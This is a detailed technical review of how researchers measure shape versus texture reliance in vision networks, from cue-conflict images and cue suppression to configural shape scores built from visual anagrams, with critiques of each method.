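Style transfer separates shape from texture less cleanly than the formula for G suggests. The sums discard each feature's location, but a feature may itself respond to a piece of local shape, such as an ear or a chair leg, which can then reappear anywhere in the blended image. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Tom Burgert and colleagues give the example of a boat combined with the texture of chairs, in which parts of the chairs' contours survive. A network that classifies this image as a chair may be responding to one of those contours. Texture images made of whole bottles or clocks have the same problem even before blending, because they already contain the objects' shapes.

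The shape cue also mixes overall form with local contours. Kim and colleagues compared how well networks did on each category in cue-conflict images, silhouettes and edge drawings. Success with the shape cue correlated mainly with success on edge drawings, and not with success on silhouettes. A network that names the shape in a cue-conflict image may therefore be using short contours rather than the overall form.

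Another objection is that style transfer covers the background with elephant skin as well as the cat, whereas the original photograph had a white background. A BagNet averages the evidence from all patches, so if the cat fills a third of the picture, the skin around it gets twice as much weight as everything inside the cat's outline. ResNet-50 also averages over positions, which may have a similar effect.

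Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, tested this objection by fading the background to white in steps. For each image, they checked whether a model's internal features were closer to those of an image with the same shape or one with the same texture. With the full textured background, ResNet-50's features were closer to the shape match in about 2% of trials. On white, this rose to slightly more than half. A vision transformer and CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, reached 70–80%.

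The background has a large effect on the score. But choosing the shape match is easier than recognising a cat, because the shape match had exactly the same outline as the first image. Even ResNet-50s with random weights, which cannot recognise anything, strongly favoured the shape match on a white background. Tartaglini and colleagues suspected that overlapping outlines might explain this, so they moved the objects to random positions, and the models still favoured shape. The experiment therefore shows that the textured background exaggerates texture bias, but it does not show that a trained ResNet-50 recognises categories by shape. In the original study, Geirhos and colleagues also found that the networks' texture bias was weaker when they filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white.

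The human scores are also open to question because, as Burgert and colleagues point out, the answer icons were silhouettes. An unsure participant could match the outline of the elephant-skinned cat to the cat icon, but no icon looked like elephant skin. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues had told ten other people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture category, and even they showed a substantial shape bias. This suggests that shape is hard to ignore, but the control used the same icons, so it doesn't answer the objection.

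The textures may also have been hard for people to recognise. When Kim and colleagues asked participants to name both categories in cue-conflict images, participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42%. In one image, the elephant-skin texture is so strong that the keyboard's shape is unrecognisable, while in others the shape dominates. A shape bias of 96% therefore partly reflects which cue people could recognise.

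Finally, the test restricts a network's answers to 16 categories. Suppose an image has the shape of a cat, and a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second. Rabbit isn't among the categories, so the test records "cat", and the network gets credit for a shape that it didn't put first. With restricted labels, the convolutional networks tested by Kim and colleagues named the shape in an average of 20% of images and the texture in 30%. With all 1,000 labels, they named the shape in only 4% and the texture in 21%. ResNet-50's shape bias changed little, from just under 20% to 22%. The restriction does more to make networks look competent on these images than to create the texture bias.

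### Showing shape and texture in separate images

Kim and colleagues built a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, that puts shape and texture in separate images. The shapes come from ten categories with distinctive forms, such as clock, hourglass and iPod, and the textures come from ten with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral. To make each shape image, a program finds the object in a photograph, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make each texture image, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them so that no outline remains.

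To check that people could recognise the cues, they had 66 people classify the new images and 22 people classify the cue-conflict images. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed rate of agreement between participants, and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

| Images | Agreement on shape | Agreement on texture | Shape named correctly | Texture named correctly |
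|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 0.73 | 0.29 | 78% | 42% |
| REFINED-BIAS | 0.98 | 0.80 | 99% | 87% |

The new score, which they call sensitivity, uses the position of the correct label in the network's ranking of all its labels. If the label has rank rᵢ for image i, then over N images

sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1/rᵢ

A correct label contributes 1 if it ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and 1/100 if it ranks hundredth. Each network gets one score for shape sensitivity and another for texture sensitivity. It also gets a shape preference, which is its shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two.

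BagNets with 9-, 17- and 33-pixel patches had shape sensitivities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.24, and texture sensitivities of 0.72, 0.80 and 0.80. The texture images therefore contain plenty of information at small scales, and the shape images are hard to recognise from small patches.

Kim and colleagues then compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 that differed in their training. The table averages the published scores within each group.

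| Training method | Versions | Cue-conflict shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 1 | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Mixing pairs of images or masking regions | 8 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Distorting texture | 5 | 32% | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Images meant to teach shape | 3 | 30% | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Contrastive learning, as in SimCLR | 3 | 24% | 0.62 | 0.47 |
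| Adversarial training | 12 | 52% | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples with their correct labels, produced by far the highest shape biases on the cue-conflict test, but shape sensitivity was slightly below the baseline. One version, trained on especially large adversarial changes, had a shape bias of 74%, while its shape sensitivity fell to 0.43. Networks trained with mixing and masking became much better at recognising shapes and somewhat better at recognising textures, but their cue-conflict shape bias fell slightly.

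Kim and colleagues treat these results as evidence that their benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, works. They expected the first four methods below the baseline to increase shape preference and adversarial training not to change it, and the results matched all five expectations. This validation is rather circular, because whether adversarial training makes networks prefer shape is one of the questions a benchmark should help answer. The result also depends on the categories. When they repeated the test with categories that have neither a distinctive shape nor a distinctive texture, adversarial training produced a significant shift and the other four methods did not. Because the shape images are white line drawings on black, a higher score could also come from greater tolerance of unusual images or from better use of shape.

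Separating shape from texture is still an improvement, but the benchmark doesn't separate local from global shape. Kim and colleagues count both as shape, and the details that distinguish an iPod from a comic book are mostly inside the outline.

### Removing cues from everyday photographs

Burgert and colleagues avoid artificial blends altogether. They use cue suppression, which means removing one kind of information from an ordinary image and measuring the loss of accuracy. They took 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of the 16 categories, and altered each in four ways:

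- Coarse shuffling cuts the image into a 3-by-3 grid and rearranges the squares, each about 75 pixels wide.
- Fine shuffling does the same with a 6-by-6 grid of squares about 37 pixels wide.
- A bilateral filter suppresses texture by averaging each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, which smooths fur but keeps strong edges.
- Conversion to greyscale removes colour.

Twenty people saw each image as briefly as in the cue-conflict experiment, but chose from a list of written category names, with a "not clear" button for images they couldn't recognise. Each score below is a viewer's accuracy on altered images divided by that viewer's accuracy on the originals.

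| | Coarse shuffling | Fine shuffling | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28% when the images were finely shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this reliance. The ranking of cues also depends on the subject matter, since networks trained on satellite images relied more on texture and those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

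The evidence against a pure texture account is good. Fine shuffling leaves the texture inside each square intact, so a network that needed only fine texture should have performed far better. The evidence that the network needed *local* shape in particular is weaker, because fine shuffling also destroys the silhouette and the arrangement of the parts, and breaks up the object more thoroughly than coarse shuffling does at every scale larger than a square.

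The difference in accuracy between the two grids does not separate local shape from texture either. Coarse shuffling leaves about 44% of 33-pixel patches intact, and fine shuffling leaves about 3%. A model that uses only these patches and ignores their positions would therefore probably lose much more accuracy under fine shuffling, whether the patches contained local shapes such as ear tips or coarse textures such as a leopard's spots.

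The 83% after coarse shuffling is in some ways more informative. Coarse shuffling breaks up the silhouette and rearranges the animal's parts, but ResNet-50 lost only about a sixth of its accuracy. This suggests that the model depends only weakly on global arrangement, although a square a third of the image wide can hold a whole face with its features in place. People lost even less accuracy, and few would conclude that they ignore overall form. A viewer that normally relies on one cue can often use another when the first is missing.

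Shuffling also adds seams between the squares. To test their effect, Burgert and colleagues pasted only the seams from shuffled images onto intact ones. With an 8-by-8 grid, the ResNet-50 with basic training scored 54% on intact images with added seams and 7% on shuffled images, so the artificial edges alone caused a large part of the loss. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, scored 91% and 35%, which shows that tolerance of seams varies a lot between networks. Some of the gap between people and ResNet-50 under fine shuffling may come from the seams rather than from how each uses shape.

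Two choices in the experiment make the absolute numbers less general. First, the photographs were mostly the ones that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, so they probably contained unusually clear cues. Across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, many of which differ only in fine detail, a ResNet-50 kept on average only 62% of its accuracy after smoothing and 24% after fine shuffling. Second, the main experiment counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the category a probability above 0.5. Counting the highest-scoring category instead raises ResNet-50's figure for fine shuffling from 28% to 36%. Neither choice changes which of the two cues matters more to the network. Fine shuffling did more damage than smoothing in 88% of the 1,000 categories.

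### Matching the amount of damage

A comparison between two manipulations is fair only if they are about equally destructive. Burgert and colleagues measured that the bilateral filter left 52% of the fine detail in the images, while fine shuffling left 18% of the contour structure. A network that relied equally on texture and shape might lose more accuracy from shuffling because shuffling removed more.

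Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. Their Semantic Degradation Index estimates how much a manipulation blurs the differences between categories, without consulting the networks under test. It works in four steps:

1. A program divides each image into regions of several sizes and measures the strength of the brightness and colour variation in each region at several scales and orientations. These measurements, called wavelet features, follow a fixed formula and involve no trained network.
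2. Two standard statistical methods, fitted only on the unaltered images, compress the measurements into at most 15 numbers that separate the 16 categories as well as possible.
3. In this space, the program calculates J = S_B / S_W. S_B measures how far the category averages lie from the overall average, and S_W measures how far the images of each category scatter around their own average.
4. It repeats the calculation for the altered images in the same space and compares the two values:

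index = 1 − J_altered / J_original

If J falls from 2.0 for the original photographs to 1.2 after blurring, the index is 0.4, meaning that 40% of the measured separation is lost. Jiang and colleagues blurred and warped the images by many different amounts, then compared how much accuracy networks kept at similar index values. All five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blurring than under warping. From this, the researchers conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the reverse of Burgert and colleagues' result.

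Jiang and colleagues changed the manipulations as well as the matching. They replaced the bilateral filter with Gaussian blur, which softens edges along with texture, and replaced shuffling with grid distortion, which bends the image as if it were printed on rubber. At the representative settings they report before any matching, ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion, and blur was already more damaging for four of the five networks. The choice of manipulations therefore accounts for at least part of the reversal. Applying the index to the original filter and shuffling would show how much the matching contributes.

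The two manipulations also fit the labels "texture" and "shape" imperfectly. At its representative setting, the blur reduced one measure of contour structure to 57% of its original value, so some of the drop in accuracy may be due to lost local shape. Grid distortion bends every contour but largely keeps neighbouring parts next to each other, with the ears still near the eyes, so a network that uses the arrangement of parts could lose little accuracy.

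The index has its own weakness, because equal values mean equal damage only to what the wavelet features capture. A network may use other information, or ignore some of what the features capture. The features also record where in the image each variation occurs, so warping can raise the index by moving contours even if the object stays easy to recognise. In that case, a warp and a blur with the same index would not be equally harmful, and comparing them would exaggerate reliance on texture. Jiang and colleagues make a similar criticism of the earlier shape measures, which fall sharply when an image moves sideways by five pixels.

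The fitting is also a concern because the statistical methods use up to 512 dimensions at an intermediate stage and only 800 images, and the baseline J comes from those same images. Part of the measured separation may be specific to those photographs and disappear under any alteration. Three other ways of calculating the separation gave broadly similar trends, but this checks the formula rather than the choice of features. Jiang and colleagues accept that their conclusion depends on the manipulations, networks, photographs and features they used.

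### Preference, sensitivity and reliance

These experiments measure three different properties. Preference is which cue determines a viewer's answer when the cues disagree. Sensitivity is how well a viewer recognises an object from one cue alone. Reliance is how much accuracy a viewer loses on ordinary images when a cue is removed.

A simple case shows how much they can differ. Suppose a network adds up evidence for each category. The fur in a photograph of a cat gives "cat" 3 points and the outline gives it 2, while no other category gets more than 1.

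| Image | Evidence for "cat" | Strongest rival | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 3 + 2 = 5 | 1 | cat |
| Fur removed | 2 | 1 | cat |
| Outline removed | 3 | 1 | cat |
| Elephant skin in place of fur | 2 | 3 (elephant) | elephant |

If all its images were like this, the network would have a shape bias of 0%, because it would always prefer texture to shape. But it would not rely on texture, since it could recognise every object just as accurately from either cue alone.

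The cue-conflict result and Burgert and colleagues' result are therefore compatible, despite the titles of the two papers. ResNet-50 can follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still classify most photographs after smoothing. Some later work has adopted this distinction, such as *The Shape of Events* (2026), which describes its network's raised shape bias as a shift in preference and not a strict reduction in reliance on texture.

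Adversarially trained networks get high shape scores on the cue-conflict test. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a fault in the test, because the training made networks no better at recognising shapes. But the scores could accurately measure preference. A network that has learned to disregard faint variations between pixels might give less weight to elephant skin when the image also has a cat's outline, without being any better at recognising the outline alone. REFINED-BIAS can't rule this out, because it never puts shape and texture in conflict. Its "preference" score is a ratio of the network's sensitivities to the two cues, whereas the cue-conflict score is the share of conflicts in which the network chooses shape.

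This distinction does not explain the disagreement between Burgert and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues, because both groups set out to measure how much models rely on each cue in ordinary photographs and reached opposite conclusions. For now, neither ranking of local shape and texture looks secure, because fine shuffling removes much more than local shape and Gaussian blur removes more than texture. Kayyam reports that texture outweighed shape under both cue conflict and cue suppression, but on small artificial images of squares and circles.

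People differ from the older convolutional networks however this dispute is settled. They named shapes more often than networks did in cue-conflict images, and kept more of their accuracy than a conventionally trained ResNet-50 under every manipulation that Burgert and colleagues tried. It is less clear which aspect of shape explains this difference. A cue-conflict image preserves local contours, such as ear tips, along with the silhouette. REFINED-BIAS draws both in the same white lines, and fine shuffling damages local contours, silhouette and configuration together. A network could therefore improve on all three tests by getting better at recognising local contours.

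## Configural shape: recognising an object by the arrangement of its parts

A network can rely on shape more than texture and still ignore configuration, the arrangement of an object's parts, because many of the shapes in a picture are small. Suppose a network adds up evidence from short contours wherever they occur. In the image of the cat with elephant skin, the ear tips, a paw and the curve of the tail might add 4 points for "cat", while the skin adds 3 for "elephant". If every cue-conflict image gave this result, the network's shape bias would be 100%. But moving the ears to the end of the tail wouldn't change the 4 points, so the network would still output "cat".

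Most tests of configural shape keep an object's parts but disturb their arrangement. This shows whether a network needs the arrangement to recognise the object, but not whether it can use it. A newer test builds two different objects from the same pieces, so a network can name both only by using the arrangement.

### Scrambled and saw-toothed silhouettes

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, mainly tested VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16. They gave it 40 black silhouettes and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five out of 1,000. VGG-19 got 20 right: 13 of the 20 manufactured objects and 7 of the 20 animals. It may have done better with manufactured objects because a hammer's claw or a trombone's tubes identify the object by themselves, whereas animals differ more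 in their proportions.

The errors also suggested that the network was using short contours. One silhouette showed a bear whose outline was mostly straight lines. People recognised it easily, but VGG-19's guesses included a warplane, a stretcher and a couch, which, unlike real bears, have straight edges.

To test this idea, Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes that VGG-19 classified correctly: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. They made one version of each by rearranging its parts while keeping most of the edges, and another by cutting small saw teeth into the outline while keeping the overall form. Ten people were shown the rearranged silhouettes and ten others the saw-toothed ones, and all wrote down what they saw.

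| | Ordinary silhouettes | Parts rearranged | Saw-toothed outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, correct label in top five | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| People, one second | 97% | 23% | 92% |
| People, unlimited time | 95% | 37% | 97% |

The human results for ordinary silhouettes come from 24 other objects, which were also shown to the people who saw the rearranged silhouettes. Among the rearranged objects, VGG-19 missed only the shirt, for which its guesses included "sweatshirt".

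Even with only six images, a difference as large as 5 of 6 against 0 of 6 would be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.02 on Fisher's exact test). The cause is less clear, because saw teeth add new local contours as well as removing the old ones. VGG-19 classified several of the saw-toothed objects as poodles and other curly-haired dogs, so the teeth may have provided evidence for fur that outweighed any information from the outline.

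The comparison with people is also uneven. VGG-19 has to rank its 1,000 labels for every image and can't reject them all. Every participant pointed out that the rearranged objects were not real examples of their categories, and one described the violin as "some pieces of a broken guitar". Some of the people's errors were therefore refusals to give a rearranged object its original name.

In Baker and colleagues' experiment, VGG-19 didn't need the overall outline to name these objects, and the outline alone wasn't enough when the small contours suggested something else. This supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that such networks "have no access to global object shapes".

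### Animals with one half turned round

In 2022, Nicholas Baker and James Elder used animal silhouettes to test sensitivity to the arrangement of parts. They cut each silhouette across the middle, flipped the lower half from left to right and rejoined the halves. They called the results "Frankensteins", according to Elder's university, York. A Frankenstein bear has nearly all of a bear's contours, but its hind legs are under its head.

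People recognised fewer Frankensteins than whole animals, while the networks did about equally well on both. Baker and Elder also tried changes to training and architecture meant to make networks more brain-like, but none produced human-like sensitivity to configuration. In *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape*, Baker (2022) published the raw data, which also cover a condition with fragmented silhouettes. This condition is a useful comparison because cutting a silhouette can damage the outline as well as the arrangement.

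Doshi and colleagues point out two weaknesses of this method. Flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, so a frog seen from above would look the same. A black silhouette also hides the eyes, mouth and other inner parts, so it can show only the arrangement of the parts that stick out.

### Relations between shapes

Configuration is one kind of relation, and networks may have trouble with relations in general. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (Baker, Garrigan and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work on networks trained to tell squares from circles. These networks classified a large square with sides made of small curves as a circle, and a large circle made of small corners as a square.

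For the new experiments, the researchers retrained all the weights of AlexNet and ResNet-50, both already trained on ImageNet, on pictures that illustrated a rule. One rule was whether two blobs had the same shape, regardless of size and position. Another was whether a red dot lay inside or outside the only closed outline among many loose fragments. The third was whether the polygon containing a red dot had more sides than the polygon next to it. The researchers then tested the networks on the same rule with different shapes, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

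| Rule | Network | Shapes as in training | New shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different | AlexNet | 82% | 50–58% |
| Same or different | ResNet-50 | 56% | 45–50% |
| Inside or outside | AlexNet | 74% | 57–65% |
| Inside or outside | ResNet-50 | 99.8% | 60–77% |
| More or fewer sides | AlexNet | 99.7% | 50% |
| More or fewer sides | ResNet-50 | 100% | 50% |

People practised on 150 images and were told only whether each answer was right. Their accuracy on the new shapes did not differ significantly from their accuracy at the end of practice. Only six people took the first two tests and twelve the third, but their advantage over the networks was large.

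The polygon result shows how a network can get a perfect score without learning the rule. Training used shapes with three to five sides. An equilateral triangle has corners of 60° and a regular pentagon has corners of 108°. Baker and colleagues suggest that a network could therefore learn to answer "more" when the dot is near a wide corner and "fewer" when it is near a narrow one, with a few extra rules for squares. The new polygons had six, eight or ten sides and corners of at least 120°, and AlexNet answered "more" for nearly every image.

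People already knew what "same", "inside" and "more" mean when they came to these tasks, so the experiment doesn't compare two learners that start from nothing. Recognising a cat also doesn't require such abstract rules. A network could learn that ears belong above eyes without learning a concept of "above" that applies to dots and blobs. Hojin Jang and colleagues found in 2025, using letters made of smaller elements, that convolutional networks can learn to use configuration when the training task depends on it. For ordinary models, the question is whether training on photographs leads them to do so.

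### Two animals from the same sixteen squares

Doshi and colleagues built a test that cannot be solved from local content alone. Each item is a visual anagram, here a pair of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

The pictures come from a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into an image matching a written description by removing a little of the noise at a time. For the wolf and the elephant, it works as follows:

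1. The program starts with a square of random noise, divided into a 4-by-4 grid, and picks a random rearrangement of the 16 pieces.
2. It estimates what noise to remove so that the grid looks more like a painting of a wolf.
3. It rearranges the pieces and estimates what noise to remove so that the new grid looks more like a painting of an elephant.
4. It puts the second estimate back into the original order, adds it to the first, and uses the total to clean up the grid a little: ε = ε_wolf + Π⁻¹(ε_elephant), where Π⁻¹ undoes the rearrangement.
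5. It repeats these steps until the noise is gone, then runs a second round to enlarge the picture from 64 to 256 pixels a side.

Every description specifies simple black paint on a grey background, so colour and material don't distinguish the animals. Each piece must work in both pictures, so a dark curve that is the wolf's back in one might be part of the elephant's trunk in the other.

The test uses nine animals: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. To get a model's answer, the experimenters take its scores for all 1,000 ImageNet categories and find the highest one belonging to each animal. The animal with the highest of these scores is the answer. The Configural Shape Score (CSS) is the share of pairs in which the model names both pictures correctly:

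CSS = (1/N) Σᵢ [f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(x′ᵢ) = y′ᵢ]

Here xᵢ and x′ᵢ are the two pictures in pair i, yᵢ and y′ᵢ are the correct animals, and the bracket equals 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. A model guessing at random gets each picture right 1/9 of the time, so its expected score is 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or about 1.2%.

A model that ignores arrangement entirely would have a CSS of exactly 0, which is worse than guessing, because it would give the same answer to both pictures in a pair when the correct answers differ. It could still name up to half of the individual pictures correctly.

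### Scores and sampling error

The main test has 72 pairs, the number of ways to choose one of nine animals for the first picture and a different one for the second (9 × 8). Each published percentage corresponds, after rounding, to a whole number of pairs out of 72. The table adds these counts and a 95% Wilson interval for each score.

| Model | CSS | Pairs correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
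| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 2.8% | 2 | 1–10% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 1.4% | 1 | 0–7% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 5.6% | 4 | 2–13% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% | 12 | 10–27% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 23.6% | 17 | 15–35% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 61.1% | 44 | 50–72% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 77.8% | 56 | 67–86% |
| EVA-CLIP-G/14 | 77.8% | 56 | 67–86% |

The last five rows cover one convolutional network and four vision transformers. In the names, the letter gives the model's size and the number gives the width of its patches in pixels. DINOv2 is trained without labels. One copy of the network is given small crops of an image and learns to match the output of another copy that is given larger crops. SigLIP and EVA-CLIP learn by matching images to captions.

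The standard error of a score p is √(p(1 − p)/72), which is 5.0 percentage points for the supervised ViT-B/16, 5.7 for DINOv2-B/14 and 4.9 for SigLIP. The 7-point difference between ResNet-50 and the supervised ViT-B/16 could easily be chance. The supervised ViT-B/16 and SigLIP name ImageNet photographs about equally well (76% and 75%), but the 54-point difference between their scores is too large to attribute to chance.

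Doshi and colleagues later made 1,440 pairs and retested all 86 of their models. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99. With that many pairs, the standard error is at most 1.3 points, so sampling error is no longer a serious objection to the ranking. But they used the same method to make the larger set, so it doesn't address objections to the images themselves.

For comparison, human participants saw each of the 144 pictures for three quarters of a second, followed by half a second of visual noise, and then chose one of nine icons. The best models came close to the human score. However, the paper shows that score only as a dashed line on a chart, and its appendix describes the procedure but gives neither the score nor the number of participants. This makes the comparison hard to check, and readers can't calculate the human score's margin of error.

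### Seams, cropping and black paint

A model might identify the animal from small features where two pieces meet. Two dark curves placed side by side can look like an ear, and this would happen in only one of the two pictures. Doshi and colleagues use the BagNets to argue against this explanation. Some of a BagNet's patches straddle the seams, so it should do well if small features there reveal the animal, but all three BagNets scored close to chance.

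The largest BagNet did slightly better than guessing, which would produce 0.9 correct pairs on average and 4 or more only about 1% of the time, so there may be a little usable information where the pieces meet. More importantly, each puzzle piece is 64 pixels wide, while the largest BagNet patch is 33. The BagNet results therefore can't rule out larger clues, such as a face that forms across two neighbouring pieces. A model that recognised such a face would be using configuration, but only over part of the animal.

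The two pictures are also less alike than the description implies, because the experimenters crop each from 256 to 224 pixels before showing it to a model, removing 16 pixels from every side. A corner piece loses 44% of its area and a middle piece loses none, so moving a piece between these positions changes how much of it is visible. This is another reason a model with no sensitivity to arrangement could give two different answers, although the BagNets gained little from it.

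It is also unclear whether the pieces keep their orientation. The formal description mentions only moving the pieces, but the discussion of seams also mentions rotating them. Rotation would turn a horizontal edge into a vertical one, so the pictures would differ in local shape as well as configuration.

A low CSS can also come from general difficulty with these paintings. If a model names each picture correctly with probability p, and its successes on the two pictures are independent, it will name both correctly with probability p². A model that recognised half of the individual pictures would then score 25%, about what the supervised ViT-B/16 got. Doshi and colleagues reply that even models with a poor CSS can classify single anagram pictures, so the black paint is not the main obstacle. This is reasonable evidence that the models don't fail completely on the style. Publishing each model's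 single-picture accuracy alongside its CSS would be better, because a CSS well below p² would mean that the model tends to give both pictures the same name.

Style may matter most in comparisons between models with different training. The supervised ViT-B/16 learned almost entirely from photographs, whereas SigLIP learned from captioned web images, which probably include many paintings and drawings. SigLIP also classified each picture by comparing it with written category names, while the other models used classifiers fitted to ImageNet's labels. Some of the 54 points may come from these differences. One diffusion model made all the pictures, so they cover only the animals and poses that it can fit into two arrangements at once.

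### Raising shape bias without raising CSS

Doshi and colleagues tested three methods that raised shape bias substantially, but CSS rose only slightly or not at all. If shape bias measured the use of overall form, CSS should have risen with it. The methods were training on photographs repainted in the styles of paintings, adversarial training, and top-k sparsity, in which each layer passes on only the outputs of its most active units. In adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, shape bias increased with the size of the adversarial changes used in training, while CSS stayed about the same.

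They corrected the ordinary shape bias score to take account of how often the network names the shape:

corrected shape bias = √(N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)) × √(N_shape / N_total)

In Kim and colleagues' example, two networks both had an ordinary shape bias of 80%, but one identified the shape in only 8% of images and the other in 80%. Their corrected scores are 25% and 80%, respectively. A lenient score therefore does not fully explain the result. Even an increase in correct shape answers, which repainting can produce, did little to raise CSS.

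Their other analyses suggest what changed instead. Removing the misleading texture from the background of the cue-conflict images increased ordinary networks' shape bias about as much as repainted training did with the background texture left in. They also mapped which pixels most affected the answers of a ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs. These pixels often formed small, textured fragments rather than the whole object. Such maps can be misleading about how a network combines evidence, but they are consistent with the low CSS.

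Across all 86 models, CSS and corrected shape bias correlate at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Models with a high CSS tend to have a high shape bias, but models with a high shape bias less reliably have a high CSS.

### How the high-scoring transformers combine distant patches

In a vision transformer, information passes between patches only through attention, so blocking some of these exchanges can show which ones matter. Doshi and colleagues did this in DINOv2-B/14, which divides an image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches. In one layer at a time, they let each patch attend either only to patches within one or two steps of it or only to patches farther away, measuring distance as horizontal plus vertical steps. They did not restrict the class token, an extra list of numbers that collects information from all the patches and provides the final description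 of the image.

Limiting patches to their neighbours greatly changed the class token and reduced CSS, especially in the middle layers. Blocking the neighbours had little or no effect. In the supervised ViT-B/16, limiting patches to their neighbours changed the class token less.

Only 13 of the 256 patches are within two steps of a given patch, counting the patch itself. Allowing only neighbours therefore removes about 95% of the connections, while blocking neighbours removes about 5%. The number of connections lost, regardless of their length, could explain some of the difference in effect. A fairer test would connect each patch to 13 others chosen at random. The milder effect on the supervised ViT-B/16 shows that losing most connections isn't equally harmful to every transformer, although its CSS was already so low that it couldn't fall as far.

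Two patches can count as "distant" while lying in the same puzzle piece, because three steps in DINOv2-B/14 is 42 pixels and a piece is 64 pixels wide. The experiment therefore shows that DINOv2 needs connections longer than two patches, but not that it compares one end of the animal with the other.

Deeper models can sometimes recover from damage to a single layer, so Doshi and colleagues also blocked long connections in every layer before or after a chosen point, in DINOv2 models of four sizes. The final class token changed most when the blocking included the middle layers. This test measured how much the token changed, not how many animals the model then named.

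How a transformer encodes position seems to matter as well. The standard ViT-B/16 adds a learned code for each patch's absolute position. An alternative, called rotary position embedding, turns the query and key vectors through angles that depend on the patches' positions. If Rᵢ is the rotation for position i, then

(Rᵢq) · (Rⱼk) = q · (Rⱼ₋ᵢk)

The match between two patches therefore depends on the offset between them, j − i, and not on where the pair lies in the image. The CSS of supervised ViT-B/16 models varied with the method:

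| Position code | CSS |
|---|---|
| Learned absolute positions | 23.6% |
| Relative positions | 38.9% |
| Rotary | 51.4% |
| Rotary plus absolute | 51.4% |
| Mixed rotary | 48.6% |
| Mixed rotary plus absolute | 52.8% |

The gain from absolute to rotary position codes is 28 points, or 20 pairs, which is much more than sampling error would produce. It suggests that training with labels doesn't by itself prevent a model from using configuration. But the comparison isolates the position code only if the training was otherwise the same. The differences among the four rotary versions are too small to interpret with 72 pairs.

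### From shared pieces to shared animals

Attention blocking doesn't work on convolutional networks, which have no attention. To compare all the models, Doshi and colleagues measured how similarly each layer represented two pictures. They used 60 pairs of each of three types: the same pieces showing different animals, different pieces showing different animals, and different pieces showing the same animal. They then calculated two quantities from the average similarities:

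influence of pieces = similarity with the same pieces and different animals − similarity with different pieces and different animals

influence of category = similarity for the same animal − similarity for different animals

In the early layers of EVA-CLIP-G/14, images made of the same pieces had the most similar representations. Just past the middle layers, two wolves made of different pieces became more similar than a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces. By the final layers, sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, shared pieces had the stronger effect in every layer, and which animal was shown made only a slight difference at the end.

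In models with a higher CSS, the pieces tended to influence the last layer less (r = −0.70) and the category more (r = 0.80). The correlation with category was almost guaranteed, because a model can't classify the animals correctly unless its last layer separates them. The correlation with the pieces is more informative, because a model could classify both animals correctly and still represent the pieces in detail.

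A follow-up, *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), looked separately at what the patches represent and where they are. In the models with a high CSS, information about position stayed intact into deeper layers, while the description of each patch changed to reflect the rest of the image. When the influence of the rest of the image was removed in the middle layers, CSS collapsed. Doshi and colleagues propose that models need both a record of where each part is and descriptions of the parts that take account of the others. The work is a conference abstract that gives no figures for these effects, so it is hard to judge how large they are or how many models they hold for.

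### Whether CSS predicts other abilities

Doshi and colleagues compared each model's CSS and corrected shape bias with four other measures. Noise robustness is accuracy under five kinds of image noise at several strengths. Foreground bias is how far a model relies on the object instead of the background. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, and phase dependence is how much accuracy changes when the experimenters swap the positions of the waves' crests between images. Critical band masking adds noise at one level of detail at a time to find which levels the model relies on.

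| Measure | Correlation with CSS | Correlation with shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Noise robustness | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Foreground bias | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Phase dependence | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Critical band masking | 0.83 | 0.55 |

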